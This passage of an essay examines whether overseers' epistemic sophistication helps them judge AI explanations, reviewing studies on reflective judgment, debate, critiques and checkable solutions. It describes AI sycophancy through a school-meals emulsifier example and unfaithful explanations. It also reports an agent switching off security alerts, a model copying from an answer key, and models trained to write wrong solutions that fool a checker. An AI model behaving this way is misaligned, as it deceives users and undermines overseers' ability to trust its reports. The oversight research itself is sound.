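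Evaluating evidence is the skill in the study most relevant to an overseer. It was also the only skill that wasn't consistent across the two cases, so a person who evaluated the evidence well in one case might do it badly in the other. The other scores measured how well people constructed arguments for and against verdicts. Someone might list four objections to a colleague's recommendation without knowing whether any of them was good.

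The war interview and the juror task also reward some of the same behavior, so a talkative person who readily mentions other points of view could do well on both. Scores on the two would then correlate even if epistemic level had no effect on the quality of the verdict. The researchers scored how people defended their verdicts and had no independent record of which verdict was right.

In another analysis of the juror data, Weinstock found that absolutists tended to defend their verdicts by turning the testimony into a story, while evaluativists more often combined separate pieces of evidence that supported the same conclusion. Brem and Rips had shown that people tell fewer stories when they can imagine better evidence. But the jurors all had plenty of testimony to work with, so a shortage of evidence can't fully explain why some people prefer stories.

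### Multiplism and COVID-19 conspiracies

*Exploring the Role of Multiplist Epistemic Beliefs on COVID-19 Conspiracies and Prevention* (Serrano, Crone and Williams, 2023) linked multiplist views of science among undergraduates to belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories.

Multiplism and belief in conspiracy theories might go together because multiplists see an epidemiologist's account of the virus as only one opinion among many, so the evidence behind it gives them no reason to prefer it to a conspiracy video. But a consistent multiplist should give both accounts equal standing, so believing the video must also depend on something else, such as distrust of the government.

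Belief in conspiracy theories could also influence a student's epistemic level. A student who already believes a conspiracy theory and keeps hearing that scientists reject it may start to say that everyone is entitled to an opinion. A measure of belief in conspiracy theories covers only claims that people should reject, so a student who distrusted every public statement about the pandemic might reject the conspiracy theories along with sound medical advice and look like a good judge.

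### How large the links usually are

*A meta-analytic review of the relationship between epistemic cognition and academic achievement* (Greene, Cartiff and Duke, 2018) pooled studies with a total sample of 159,319. Epistemic cognition here covers how people distinguish what they know from what they merely think or believe. In the UNC School of Education interview *Jeff Greene* (2018), Greene said that it had a meaningful correlation with academic achievement. The link was stronger for conceptual understanding and argumentation than for recalling facts, as we should expect if ideas about justification matter most when people have to weigh reasons.

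"Meaningful" could describe a wide range of correlations. In a sample of that size, even a correlation of 0.005 would be statistically significant if each person counted once, but it would have no practical use. With a correlation of 0.2, which is fairly typical when psychologists compare a questionnaire with school performance, the person with the higher epistemic score would also perform better in about 56 of every 100 pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, that would rise to 67. A test with a correlation of 0.2 would therefore be little help to an office manager choosing between two applicants.

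Unreliable tests may make the link look weaker than it is. If the true correlation were 0.3, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.55 and an achievement test with a reliability of 0.8 would show a correlation of only about 0.2. Greene said that some popular self-report measures seemed less useful than other methods, and recommended adding interviews, observations and learning tasks. School achievement is also an indirect measure of skill at judging arguments, because a student can earn good grades by writing strong essays and still accept someone else's weak argument.

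### Expertise, ability and motivation

Knowing the subject may matter more than having a sophisticated view of knowledge. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included irrelevant information about the brain. Novices and students taking a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included this information. Experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when the irrelevant neuroscience was added. To see that a sentence about the frontal lobes adds nothing, a reader has to know what information would add something. Believing that claims need evidence doesn't give a reader that knowledge, and a sentence about the brain may even look like evidence.

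Even so, all three groups rated the good explanations higher overall. The irrelevant neuroscience mainly made the novices and students worse at telling good explanations from bad ones.

*The ability to evaluate arguments in scientific texts* (Münchow, Richter and colleagues, 2019) cites a similar comparison, in which psychologists were better than first-year psychology students at judging the plausibility of arguments and detecting fallacies. But neither comparison separates expertise from epistemic level, because experts have usually spent years in graduate school, and advanced doctoral students scored highest on average in King and Kitchener's interviews. To find out which matters more, a researcher could ask doctoral students to judge arguments in their own field and in an unfamiliar one. If they did well only in their own field, expertise would be the better explanation.

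General ability explains part of the link but probably not all of it. In Münchow and colleagues' study, students who were better at evaluating arguments also had higher verbal intelligence. Their argument scores still predicted university grades after the researchers controlled for verbal intelligence and school grades, although only 77 students reported their university grades. The skill therefore seems to involve more than verbal intelligence, but students might have learned it from their courses without changing their general view of knowledge.

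Experiments on motivation provide better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can change a person's goal but not their epistemic level. Neuman, Weinstock and Glassner asked people to respond to fallacious arguments in different situations. Weinstock reports that people who took the role of the arguer's opponent were much more likely to address the fallacy than people who took the arguer's own role, even when the researchers prompted both. People also pointed out fallacies more often in a quarrel than in a reasoned discussion. A caseworker might therefore miss a flaw in her own recommendation that she would catch in a rival's.

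A reason can also persuade people just by being true. Neuman, Glassner and Weinstock (2004) tested this with irrelevant reasons in *The effect of a reason's truth-value on the judgment of a fallacious argument*. In one scenario, a student argues that aliens must exist because her opponent has no imagination. People who learned that the opponent really did lack imagination were more likely to accept this as support for the claim. Similarly, people may find the investigator's story more convincing because the benefits claimant's rent really did go up in March, even though that fact doesn't support the story.

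### Better discrimination or more doubt?

Suppose two people read 20 sound arguments and 10 unsound ones. Both object to eight of the unsound arguments, but the first also objects to two of the sound ones and the second to twelve. Both would score 80% on a test that contained only the unsound arguments. With the sound arguments included, the first reader has a d′ of about 2.1 and the second about 0.6, because the second wrongly rejects more than half of the sound arguments.

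Most of the evidence on epistemic level doesn't show whether people at higher levels are better at telling good arguments from bad ones or are just more skeptical. The fallacy scenarios that Weinstock describes all contain a fallacy, and the COVID-19 result concerns belief in conspiracy theories. The jurors who avoided extreme verdicts may have weighed the evidence better or may have been more cautious. The fallacy studies are more informative than the others because students had to say what was wrong, and a student who objected to everything would sometimes name the wrong fault or none.

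Münchow and colleagues come closest to measuring discrimination directly. They gave 225 students at two German universities, most of them studying psychology, two texts on smoking and on self-awareness. The texts contained 20 plausible arguments and 10 with a fault such as circular reasoning, overgeneralization or a false choice between two options. Students pressed a key to label each argument "plausible" or "implausible", and the researchers calculated the share of correct answers and d′. A student who called every argument implausible would have got a third of the answers right and a d′ of zero.

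Scores on the test were related to students' epistemological beliefs. The researchers had expected better judges to see scientific knowledge as structured but open to change, because a reader who thinks scientific truths never change has little reason to evaluate the arguments for them. This relationship is hard to explain by suspicion alone, since students who distrusted every argument would have scored lower.

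Münchow and colleagues measured beliefs by asking students to place psychology between pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "simple" and "complex". Both multiplists and evaluativists can call psychology complex and changeable, so the study doesn't show that the higher level brings better judgment. The argument test was also not very reliable (alpha = 0.64). Unsound arguments were harder to judge than sound ones, and students who identified them correctly needed more effort to do so, which suggests that time pressure could hurt even capable readers.

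The most useful comparison to test would be between multiplists and evaluativists. A consistent multiplist might accept or dismiss every argument, depending on temperament, but either way would not separate good arguments from bad. If evaluativists judge claims by the evidence, they should have a higher d′ and not just a different cut-off. In the 2006 fallacy study, evaluativists outperformed both multiplists and absolutists on the argument from ignorance, which supports this prediction for that fallacy. For arguments more generally, the evidence suggests that people at higher epistemic levels are modestly better at telling good arguments from bad, but it is too indirect to rule out that they are only more reluctant to accept arguments. None of these studies combined the Reflective Judgment Interview with a test that included both sound and unsound arguments.

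## What epistemic level adds when the explanation comes from an AI

King and Kitchener's interviews covered the safety of food additives, among other topics, and people now ask AI systems about it too. Suppose an officer who approves suppliers for a council's school meals asks an AI whether an emulsifier in a cheap brand of bread is safe for children. She mentions that she hopes it is, because any other supplier would put her over budget. The AI answers that the emulsifier is safe and cites two long animal studies and a trial in adults, none of which found harm at ordinary doses.

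All three studies are real, but the explanation's argument is weak because it covers only animals and adults and leaves out a fourth study, which found signs of gut inflammation at doses a child who eats a lot of bread might get. The explanation is also unfaithful, because the officer's preference decided the answer. If she had written that she wanted to drop the supplier, the AI would have called the emulsifier a needless risk and cited the fourth study. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

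### Three ways to read the same answer

Nobody has run this as an experiment, so the responses below are predictions from the descriptions of the stages.

A pre-reflective officer would look for somebody who knows the answer. At Stage 2, she might accept the AI's answer because it "has read everything", or because it mentions scientists. If her doctor had once warned her about emulsifiers, she might reject it just as quickly. Either way, she wouldn't ask whether any of the studies included children. At Stage 3, she might notice that the AI calls the long-term evidence incomplete, conclude that nobody knows yet, and believe what she would like to be true.

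A quasi-reflective officer at Stage 4 would want evidence and welcome it. But people at this stage tend to pick evidence that fits what they already believe, and the AI has already picked evidence that fits what she hopes. She could give three plausible reasons for her decision and still have examined the question no better than the Stage 2 officer. A colleague at the same stage who distrusts additives might dismiss the same studies as industry propaganda. At Stage 5, the officer might see that a toxicologist and a pediatrician would read the evidence differently, find both readings convincing, and pass the file to someone else, which may be the safest thing she could do.

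A reflective officer would ask how well the studies support a claim about children. She would probably look for research on children's doses, find the fourth study, and weigh the harm of wrongly approving the supplier against higher bread prices. She might still approve the supplier, but her decision would depend much less on which studies the AI cited.

Research on how people read about science gives these predictions some support. *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*, a literature review, describes think-aloud studies in which people who saw an issue as complex also saw a need to compare several documents and collect contrasting views. *Mechanisms of Epistemic Change* links better use of sources to the belief that claims have to be weighed. It links worse performance to the belief that claims are simply true or false, and also to the belief that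 they are purely subjective. However, much of this evidence is correlational. The documents in such studies also usually have an author or publisher to check, whereas an AI's answer is a single text that already looks like a comparison of several.

### Why faithfulness is different

The reflective officer could do all this without learning that her remark about the budget had decided the AI's answer. When she found the fourth study, she would probably assume that the AI's search had missed it. If the AI had cited all four studies and weighed them sensibly, she would have found no fault, even if it would have argued the opposite for someone with the opposite preference.

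A higher epistemic level should therefore help overseers judge the quality of an AI's argument. It should help much less with judging whether the explanation is faithful. This is an inference from modest evidence that people at higher levels judge human arguments better, and from the fact that the text of an explanation often doesn't reveal what produced it. In the study by Levy and colleagues, the readers were all graduates and barely beat guessing when they tried to pick out influential sentences. This fits the prediction, but nobody measured the readers' epistemic level.

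A higher level might still help a little. Reflective thinkers ask why a source deserves their trust, and the officer could ask this about the AI. She might start a new conversation, leave out the remark about her budget, and see the answer change. But to think of this test, she would need to know that AI systems can be sycophantic. If she believed only that sources can be biased, she might check who funded the studies, as she would with a human expert, and find nothing wrong. A Stage 2 officer would do better than her if a manual told the Stage 2 officer to ask every question twice.

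Reflective readers could even be more vulnerable to some unfaithful explanations. An answer that weighs four studies and admits some uncertainty fits their idea of a good answer, so it might persuade them more than it would persuade someone who only wants to know what the experts say. No study has tested this either.

### Which oversight tasks are ill-structured?

Reflective judgment concerns ill-structured problems, so there is no reason to expect a reflective overseer to be better at arithmetic. The table sorts some typical tasks.

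| Task | What would settle it | Ill-structured? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a household's income | The bank statements and a calculator | No |
| Checking that a cited study reports what the AI claims | The study | Mostly not |
| Deciding whether an emulsifier is safe for children | Nothing completely, though evidence makes some answers more probable | Yes |
| Deciding why an agent switched off security alerts | Often nothing in the records | Yes |
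| Finding out whether a user's preference changed an answer | Repeated runs with and without the preference | Not very, if the overseer can rerun the system |

The question of why a model acted is often ill-structured in both of King and Kitchener's senses. Overseers may not be able to tell from the records whether the OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts had honestly misread the instruction about Slack messages. The question is also hard to specify fully, because it isn't clear what would count as an honest mistake in a language model.

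The last row shows that better tools can make a problem less ill-structured. An officer with only one answer has to guess whether her preference affected it. If she can run the question 20 times with each preference, she mostly has to count how often each answer appears. She would still need judgment to think of testing the preference and to interpret a small difference.

How much an overseer's epistemic level matters overall would depend on the share of cases in which a higher level helps. If a fifth of the bad explanations a caseworker sees involve a disputed judgment, and a higher level would raise the share she catches from 50% to 70% in those cases only, her overall rate would rise by just four percentage points. The effect might be larger for safety staff, because automated reviewers examine the cases first and the ones that reach a person are probably harder.

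### Studies of students using ChatGPT

Several studies have examined both people's beliefs about knowledge and their use of AI, but none tests how well people judge a model's account of its own reasoning. No published study appears to have combined such a test with a measure of epistemic level.

*ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info* reports the most informative experiment. In it, 98 university students wrote texts using material from expert-written and ChatGPT-generated articles. Half the students worked alone and half worked with ChatGPT-4o. Those with ChatGPT-4o included more correct information from both kinds of article than those who worked alone, but about as much incorrect information from the ChatGPT-generated one. Epistemic beliefs explained 12% of the variation in how much of that incorrect information students included. Metacognitive bias, roughly how far students'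 confidence exceeded their accuracy, explained 10%.

If the 12% came from a single score, it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35. In about 61 of every 100 pairs of students, the one with the less favorable beliefs would include more errors. With 98 students, the true correlation could be from about 0.16 to 0.51. If the 12% came from several scores together, some of it would be due to chance, because even a useless extra score explains about 1% of the variation in a sample this size. The 12% also doesn't show which beliefs went with more errors, because a share of variation has no direction.

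Students can also avoid errors by using less of an article, so the amount of incorrect material they use doesn't by itself measure how well they separate true statements from false ones. That task was closer to judging argument quality than to judging faithfulness. The ChatGPT-generated article wasn't an account of how a model had reached a decision.

Urban, Beranová and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,289 university students about their beliefs about generative AI, both in general and on specific tasks. A statistical method that groups similar answers together produced three profiles:

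- **Uncritical** (40%): high trust in AI and little checking
- **Inconsistent** (38%): skeptical about AI in general, but trusting of specific answers
- **Critical** (22%): low trust and a strong need to check

These groups describe attitudes to AI, not ideas about what justifies a belief, so they don't necessarily match the pre-reflective, quasi-reflective and reflective levels. A Stage 2 thinker whose teacher had condemned ChatGPT could easily be in the critical group. The survey also recorded what students said about trust and checking, not whether they could tell good answers from bad.

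Nearly two in five students were in the inconsistent group. They apparently know that AI can be wrong but don't apply this to the answer in front of them. If overseers are similar, an employer would learn little by asking them whether AI output needs checking.

In a small Finnish study, *Generative AI highlights the contrast between students’ dualistic epistemic practices*, Härkki, Thorström and colleagues (2025) analyzed 12 reports by 29 student teachers who had used ChatGPT 3.5 for a research project. Their teachers had repeatedly told them to verify everything it wrote, but most groups usually copied its answers without checking them. Only two reports stated a need to check. One group wrote that it couldn't evaluate an answer because ChatGPT had given no sources. Another asked ChatGPT whether the group's research question was good, and reported that "it said 'Yes, it is'".

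Härkki and colleagues compare much of this with the lowest of Perry's nine positions, where students expect an authority to have the answer. They matched a few responses with higher positions, including that of a group that looked up a source and found that it didn't exist. But they inferred the positions from how the groups used ChatGPT and never measured them separately, so the positions can't also explain that use. Students in a hurry would have written much the same reports, and Härkki and colleagues accept that motivation, well-being and the division of work within groups may have affected the results.

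An earlier study, *Evaluating the Impact of Training on Fake News Identification with ChatGPT* (2024), measured epistemic level with a questionnaire based on Kuhn's three levels. Seventy volunteers on a course for high-school teachers attended a webinar on eight criteria for spotting fake news, then sorted four news items into categories such as "misleading" and "unproven". Their classifications differed significantly from those of a GPT-based "News Verifier" on two of the four items.

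The study's design can't support its conclusion that epistemological beliefs significantly influenced accuracy. It compared people with the News Verifier, an AI tool that could itself be wrong, so it measured agreement with the tool rather than accuracy. The webinar also introduced epistemological thinking before participants took the questionnaire, which may have changed their answers. The finding that multiplists made the most classifications may mean only that most participants were multiplists. The study is now mainly of historical interest as an early attempt to connect Kuhn's levels with an AI tool.

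*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment on how people use AI explanations when fact-checking. Participants used the AI's prediction in 73% of cases when it was correct and 36% when it was wrong. If using a prediction counts as accepting it, d′ is about 1.0, higher than in most earlier experiments on judging AI answers. Some participants said they noticed errors when the explanation didn't match the evidence. A reflective officer would make the same comparison, but the experiment doesn't show whether people at higher epistemic levels make it more often.

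### Is it a mistake to trust the AI?

The school-meals officer can't run a feeding trial, and may not be able to evaluate one. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it can be rational to rely on somebody else in that position:

1. An expert who has done the necessary research has good reasons for a belief.
2. A layperson can have good reasons to think that the expert has done this research, even if she couldn't follow it.
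3. Her own inquiry would be cruder and less reliable.
4. So she should normally accept the expert's view instead of making up her own mind.

Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Scientists do this too. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how a particular number in it was obtained.

The argument seems to apply to an AI too, if the AI is more reliable than its user. Suppose the AI answers about 95% of yes-or-no questions on food safety correctly, and the officer answers about 80% correctly on her own. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will be right in only about 17% of their disagreements. She would lose accuracy by overruling the AI every time they disagreed, however carefully she had thought about it.

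But the second step requires good reasons to trust the source, and Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if the expert is biased, dishonest or giving in to pressure. He thinks these objections matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments themselves. A sycophantic answer is biased in this way, so the officer has a good reason not to defer to the AI about the emulsifier, but she doesn't know she has it.

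Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies to Hardwig that a layperson's trust in experts needn't be blind. He lists five kinds of evidence for choosing between rival experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign of expertise, since a skilled debater can produce them too. Almost every chatbot answer is quick and smooth. Goldman also points out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's credibility if they believe whatever he says. Similarly, the officer would learn little about a model's reliability by asking three copies of it.

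An AI's track record is more useful, and a council could build one by having a toxicologist check a random sample of answers. But an overall record can hide sycophancy. If the answer users hope for is usually correct, a model that tells them what they want to hear will look accurate, but it will give wrong answers to the users whose hopes are mistaken.

Another objection is that even a reliable AI leaves its users without reasons of their own. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, separates reflective justification, where someone understands why a claim is true, from reliabilist justification, where the claim comes from a source that is usually right. In his view, language models provide only the second kind, and people who rely on them instead of understanding things gradually lose the ability to do their share of society's thinking.

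Hila bases this partly on the claim that language models only pass on what people have already justified. That claim is less convincing now that OpenAI's investigative agent can run code to test evidence, but the point about users doesn't depend on it. A user who copies a correct conclusion doesn't understand it, however the AI reached it. If the AI also gives good reasons, a user who follows and checks them can gain reflective justification.

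*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people often don't take that trouble. It uses "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so users feel they have an answer without having judged anything. This resembles what the Finnish students did, but it could also describe someone who looks up a date in an encyclopedia. Whether it does harm depends on how reliable the source is and whether anyone else has checked it.

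Hardwig and Hila disagree less than they seem to, because Hila accepts that nobody can understand the basis of everything they believe. He asks people to meet the reflective standard in their own area of competence and, outside it, to keep evaluating how reliable their sources are. By this rule, the school-meals officer may rely on others for toxicology, but the caseworker may not rely on the AI for the income rules, because knowing those rules is her job.

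Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a similar compromise. An AI's output should count as one reason among others, usually a strong one, without replacing the user's own reasons. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
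- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The officer could use at least two of these conditions. A food regulator might disagree with the AI, or she might know that children in her schools eat far more bread than the studies assumed. The condition about bias is harder to apply, because she would need more than one answer to notice the sycophancy. A defender of full deference could object that if she adds her own reasons, she will sometimes reject a correct answer. Lange replies that users who stop weighing reasons lose their expertise and can no longer recognize when the AI has failed. That seems right for an overseer, but it is a claim about what happens to people over time, and his argument for it is philosophical.

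Accepting an AI's answer can therefore reflect either a low epistemic level or good judgment, depending on the person's reasons. A Stage 2 officer might say that computers don't make mistakes, and would trust the AI regardless of the evidence. A reflective officer might say that she can't evaluate dose studies, that a toxicologist agreed with 190 of the AI's last 200 answers, and that she would stop relying on it if that number fell.

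Refusing to accept an answer isn't a sign of a high level either. A multiplist could dismiss the AI's conclusion as just another opinion without reading the studies. In *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, a study based on interviews with 21 upper secondary students about AI and science, one student said she would doubt any AI answer that contradicted her chemistry teacher, who had taught the subject for 20 years. She was deferring to an authority, as people at Stage 2 do, but she gave a reason, and for school chemistry it's a fairly good one.

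Overseers also have a duty to catch errors, which Hardwig's layperson doesn't have. The layperson only wants to believe what is true, so she can do well by accepting everything from a source that is right 95% of the time. The council employs the officer partly to catch the other 5%, which she can't do if she always defers.

### How to test the question directly

A direct test would need to measure people's epistemic level first, ideally with the Reflective Judgment Interview and several weeks before the main task, so that an hour of questions about evidence didn't make them more careful during the task. Researchers should also measure subject knowledge, verbal ability, critical thinking and familiarity with how AI systems fail. *Stages of Intellectual Development and Associated Critical Thinking Skills in College Students* (Mines, King and colleagues) found that students at higher stages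 of reflective judgment also showed better critical thinking. Without these measures, a study might mistake an effect of general ability for an effect of epistemic level.

The explanations should vary independently in argument quality and faithfulness. Researchers could ask a model ill-structured questions like the one about the emulsifier, with each user stating a preference. Experts who hadn't seen the preference would grade the arguments. To measure faithfulness, the researchers could use a version of the hint test, with the preference as the hint, and rerun each question many times with the opposite preference and with none.

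Researchers could then choose 12 explanations for each of the four combinations of strong or weak argument and faithful or unfaithful account. Every answer should match the user's stated preference. Otherwise, readers could score well just by distrusting the answers that matched. Adding a set of calculations, some with mistakes, would show whether any advantage was limited to ill-structured problems.

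For each explanation, readers would judge separately whether the reasons support the conclusion and whether those reasons produced the answer. The study should report d′ and c for both questions, to distinguish better judgment from mere suspicion. As in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the AI should be wrong fairly often, some readers should see only the answers, and readers should be able to follow the explanations but not check the answers without them.

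The hardest part would be finding enough reflective readers. Suppose each person judged 24 strong and 24 weak arguments, and true d′ varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.4. The study would then need just over 50 people at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in d′ of 0.3. Even advanced doctoral students averaged only 5.3 on the seven-stage scale. If one candidate in ten reasoned reflectively, researchers would have to interview over 500 people for an hour each. They could save time by using the quicker ranking test first and interviewing only the people who did well.

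Many of the reflective readers would probably have doctorates, which would make the effect of their epistemic level hard to separate from that of their education. Researchers could recruit doctoral students at different levels and give them questions outside their own fields. This would remove the most obvious alternative explanations, but it wouldn't prove that level causes better judgment, because researchers can't assign people to a level.

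If the predictions are right, reflective readers should have a higher d′ for argument quality on the ill-structured questions and no advantage on the calculations. Readers at every level should have a d′ close to zero for faithfulness when they have only the text. The researchers could then let everyone rerun the model with a changed question. If reflective readers did this more often, and changed the user's preference rather than an irrelevant detail, their epistemic level would help them judge faithfulness.

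## Aids and training that might improve overseers' judgments

A council that wants better oversight can redesign the screens its officers read or try to change how the officers think. New screens might take a few months to design. Changing how people think would probably take longer, since even the fastest group in King and Kitchener's ten-year study of reasoning gained only about a quarter of a stage a year.

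### Debate between two models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws in them. If the school-meals officer read a debate about the emulsifier, the copy arguing against it would probably cite the fourth study.

Michael and colleagues (2023) found that when debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. By contrast, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recount in *Confirmation bias* that when a single adviser was stronger, judges agreed with it more and were less accurate.

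Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They recruited non-experts online and asked them to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only encouraged exploratory research. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

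The table shows how often people were right before reading, and again after reading but before any discussion. The counts of people are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| What participants saw | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
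| A debate, followed by a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Debate probably helps, but not by much. After correction for multiple tests, only the 92 people who read a debate without a later discussion improved significantly. Part of their gain may be luck, because they started well below 50% and would have gained about nine points by tossing a coin the second time. Taken together, the 324 people who read a debate went from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is better than chance (the 95% range is about 53% to 64%). They finished about 10 points ahead of the people with a single adviser, although that gap could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 22 points.

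Because people had to choose one of two statements, they couldn't improve their scores by being more suspicious of everything. The gain therefore came from better telling the statements apart, and 58.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. Another human trial, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also supports debate. Its judges assessed claims about COVID-19 using the AI's arguments, without the scientific articles behind them.

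Carro and colleagues also found that people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, so an office could accept their verdicts and escalate the rest. But only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. Combining several people's answers by a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the group that talked after its debate.

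Debate does little to help overseers judge whether an explanation is faithful. The researchers assigned each debater a side, so its arguments may not be the reasons that would have led the model to its own answer. The officer could read an excellent debate about the emulsifier without learning that her remark about the budget had determined the AI's original answer. The debate might still protect her from the consequences of that influence, because the evidence that the original answer left out would be more likely to come up.

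### When the AI is usually right

Carro and colleagues' adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. A council's system is presumably right much more often, so always agreeing with it would be harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time, and its original answers were right on three of the four questions. Everyone could question the model, a version of GPT-3.5, before giving a final answer. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers, similar to the two-sided explanation in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

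Reading both arguments made people move less towards the AI's answer. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate than other participants when the AI was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and neither group beat the AI's 75%. Their stated probabilities were slightly less accurate (a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329). The study therefore doesn't establish that the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

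The conversations themselves are more encouraging. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the AI simply supported the right answer when they talked to it. In the other 40 where questioning helped, participants got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer by asking in several ways, so questioning caught about one in five of the AI's wrong answers. The researchers had suggested some tactics, such as asking for specific facts first, or presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. Offering a £6 bonus for effective questioning made no detectable difference.

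### Critiques and checkable solutions

An AI model can also write a critique that lists the flaws in an answer. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. But people who find more flaws aren't necessarily better at telling good answers from bad ones, because a model can also criticize good answers.

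False objections become a serious problem when most answers are right. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of the benefits system's wrong recommendations and 30% of its right ones. Among 1,000 recommendations with 50 wrong ones, it would make 40 justified objections and 285 unjustified ones. A caseworker who found that about seven in eight objections were groundless would probably stop reading them.

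In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had people check GPT-4's long answers by searching online, and also gave half of them GPT-4's guidance on how to evaluate its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, so searching online doesn't guarantee that overseers will find mistakes.

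Developers can instead train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with grade-school math problems, using a much weaker model as the checker. They trained one version of the stronger model to write correct solutions that the checker would accept, and another to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people working under time limits got better at checking the first version's solutions and worse at checking the second's.

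This kind of training makes honest work easier to confirm, but similar training makes a dishonest model's mistakes harder to catch. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of model wrote a solution may gain nothing. A clear solution can also be unfaithful. The model that copied 7.2% from an answer key wrote "24% of 30% is 7.2%", which is very easy to check but doesn't reveal the copying.

### Displays and questions

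An interactive display breaks an explanation into steps that the reader can open and trace to a source. The caseworker might click on the household's income and see the bank payments used to calculate it. In principle, this could help with omissions, the errors that Park and colleagues' readers missed most often, because a limit with no calculation behind it would leave a visible gap.

A display can also control when the reader sees the AI's reasons. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues that showed people explanations after a delay, only on request, or only once they had made their own decision. These measures reduced overreliance on the system but didn't eliminate it. That result alone doesn't show that people got better at telling correct recommendations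 from incorrect ones, since they may also have accepted fewer correct ones.

In a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues, people judged the logic of explanations better when they read them as questions. Fischer and colleagues give an example based on that study, in which the statement that a patient has the flu because of a headache becomes "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" In another 2023 study, Cabitza and colleagues showed physicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis. The physicians' accuracy barely improved but their confidence rose, which could make an overseer less likely to escalate a mistake.

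Fischer and colleagues sort the questions a system might ask its user by topic, including assumptions, reasons and alternatives. They discussed their scheme with two medical and three education researchers, but haven't yet tested whether it improves decisions. Such questions might bring people closer to the best they can do with support.

Some of the questions are about whether a factor in the machine's explanation is relevant. If the explanation cites income but leaves out the address, the caseworker would get a question about income. Other questions are broader, such as what is missing from the data. To help the caseworker judge whether the explanation is faithful, the system would need to ask something like "Would the recommendation change if the claimant lived elsewhere?" and then let the caseworker change the address and see the result.

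### Teaching people about knowledge

Klopp, Gathen and Stark (2026), in *Epistemological Sensitization as a Short-Term Intervention to Change Epistemological Beliefs*, tried to change readers' beliefs about knowledge instead. They randomly assigned 195 psychology students to read one of four short texts. Three described how claims in psychology can conflict, and one of these also explained why, for instance because researchers use different methods. The fourth text, for comparison, was about learning strategies. The researchers hoped the texts about conflicting claims would make absolutists and multiplists doubt their views and move towards evaluativism.

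None of the texts increased evaluativism, which was already high. On one questionnaire, students who read the text that explained the conflicts became 0.14 points more multiplist on a six-point scale. The researchers suspect that beginners couldn't follow the arguments about methods and got the impression that psychology is arbitrary.

A text that included some history of psychology reduced absolutism by 0.10 points on the same questionnaire. It also reduced multiplism on a second questionnaire, but so did the text about learning strategies, probably because the second test used a different scenario. The study tested 20 such changes at the 5% level, so about one would look significant by chance.

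These students spent an average of under four minutes on the text and then reported their beliefs again. They didn't have to judge any arguments, so even a large change in their beliefs wouldn't have shown that they had become better overseers. A 2011 study by Porsch and Bromme, which Klopp and colleagues describe, came closer to measuring behavior. After reading a text of this kind, people used sources more to evaluate what they read. But using more sources doesn't necessarily lead to better conclusions, and it didn't for the people who searched online in Recchia and colleagues' experiment.

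Longer teaching may work better than short texts. Klopp and colleagues report that Rosman and colleagues reduced both absolutism and multiplism by showing students scientific controversies and then how to resolve them. The short texts left out the resolution. A 2021 meta-analysis by Cartiff, Duke and Greene pooled studies of teaching that aimed to improve epistemic cognition, but it measured academic achievement, so even a large gain would be only indirect evidence about catching bad explanations.

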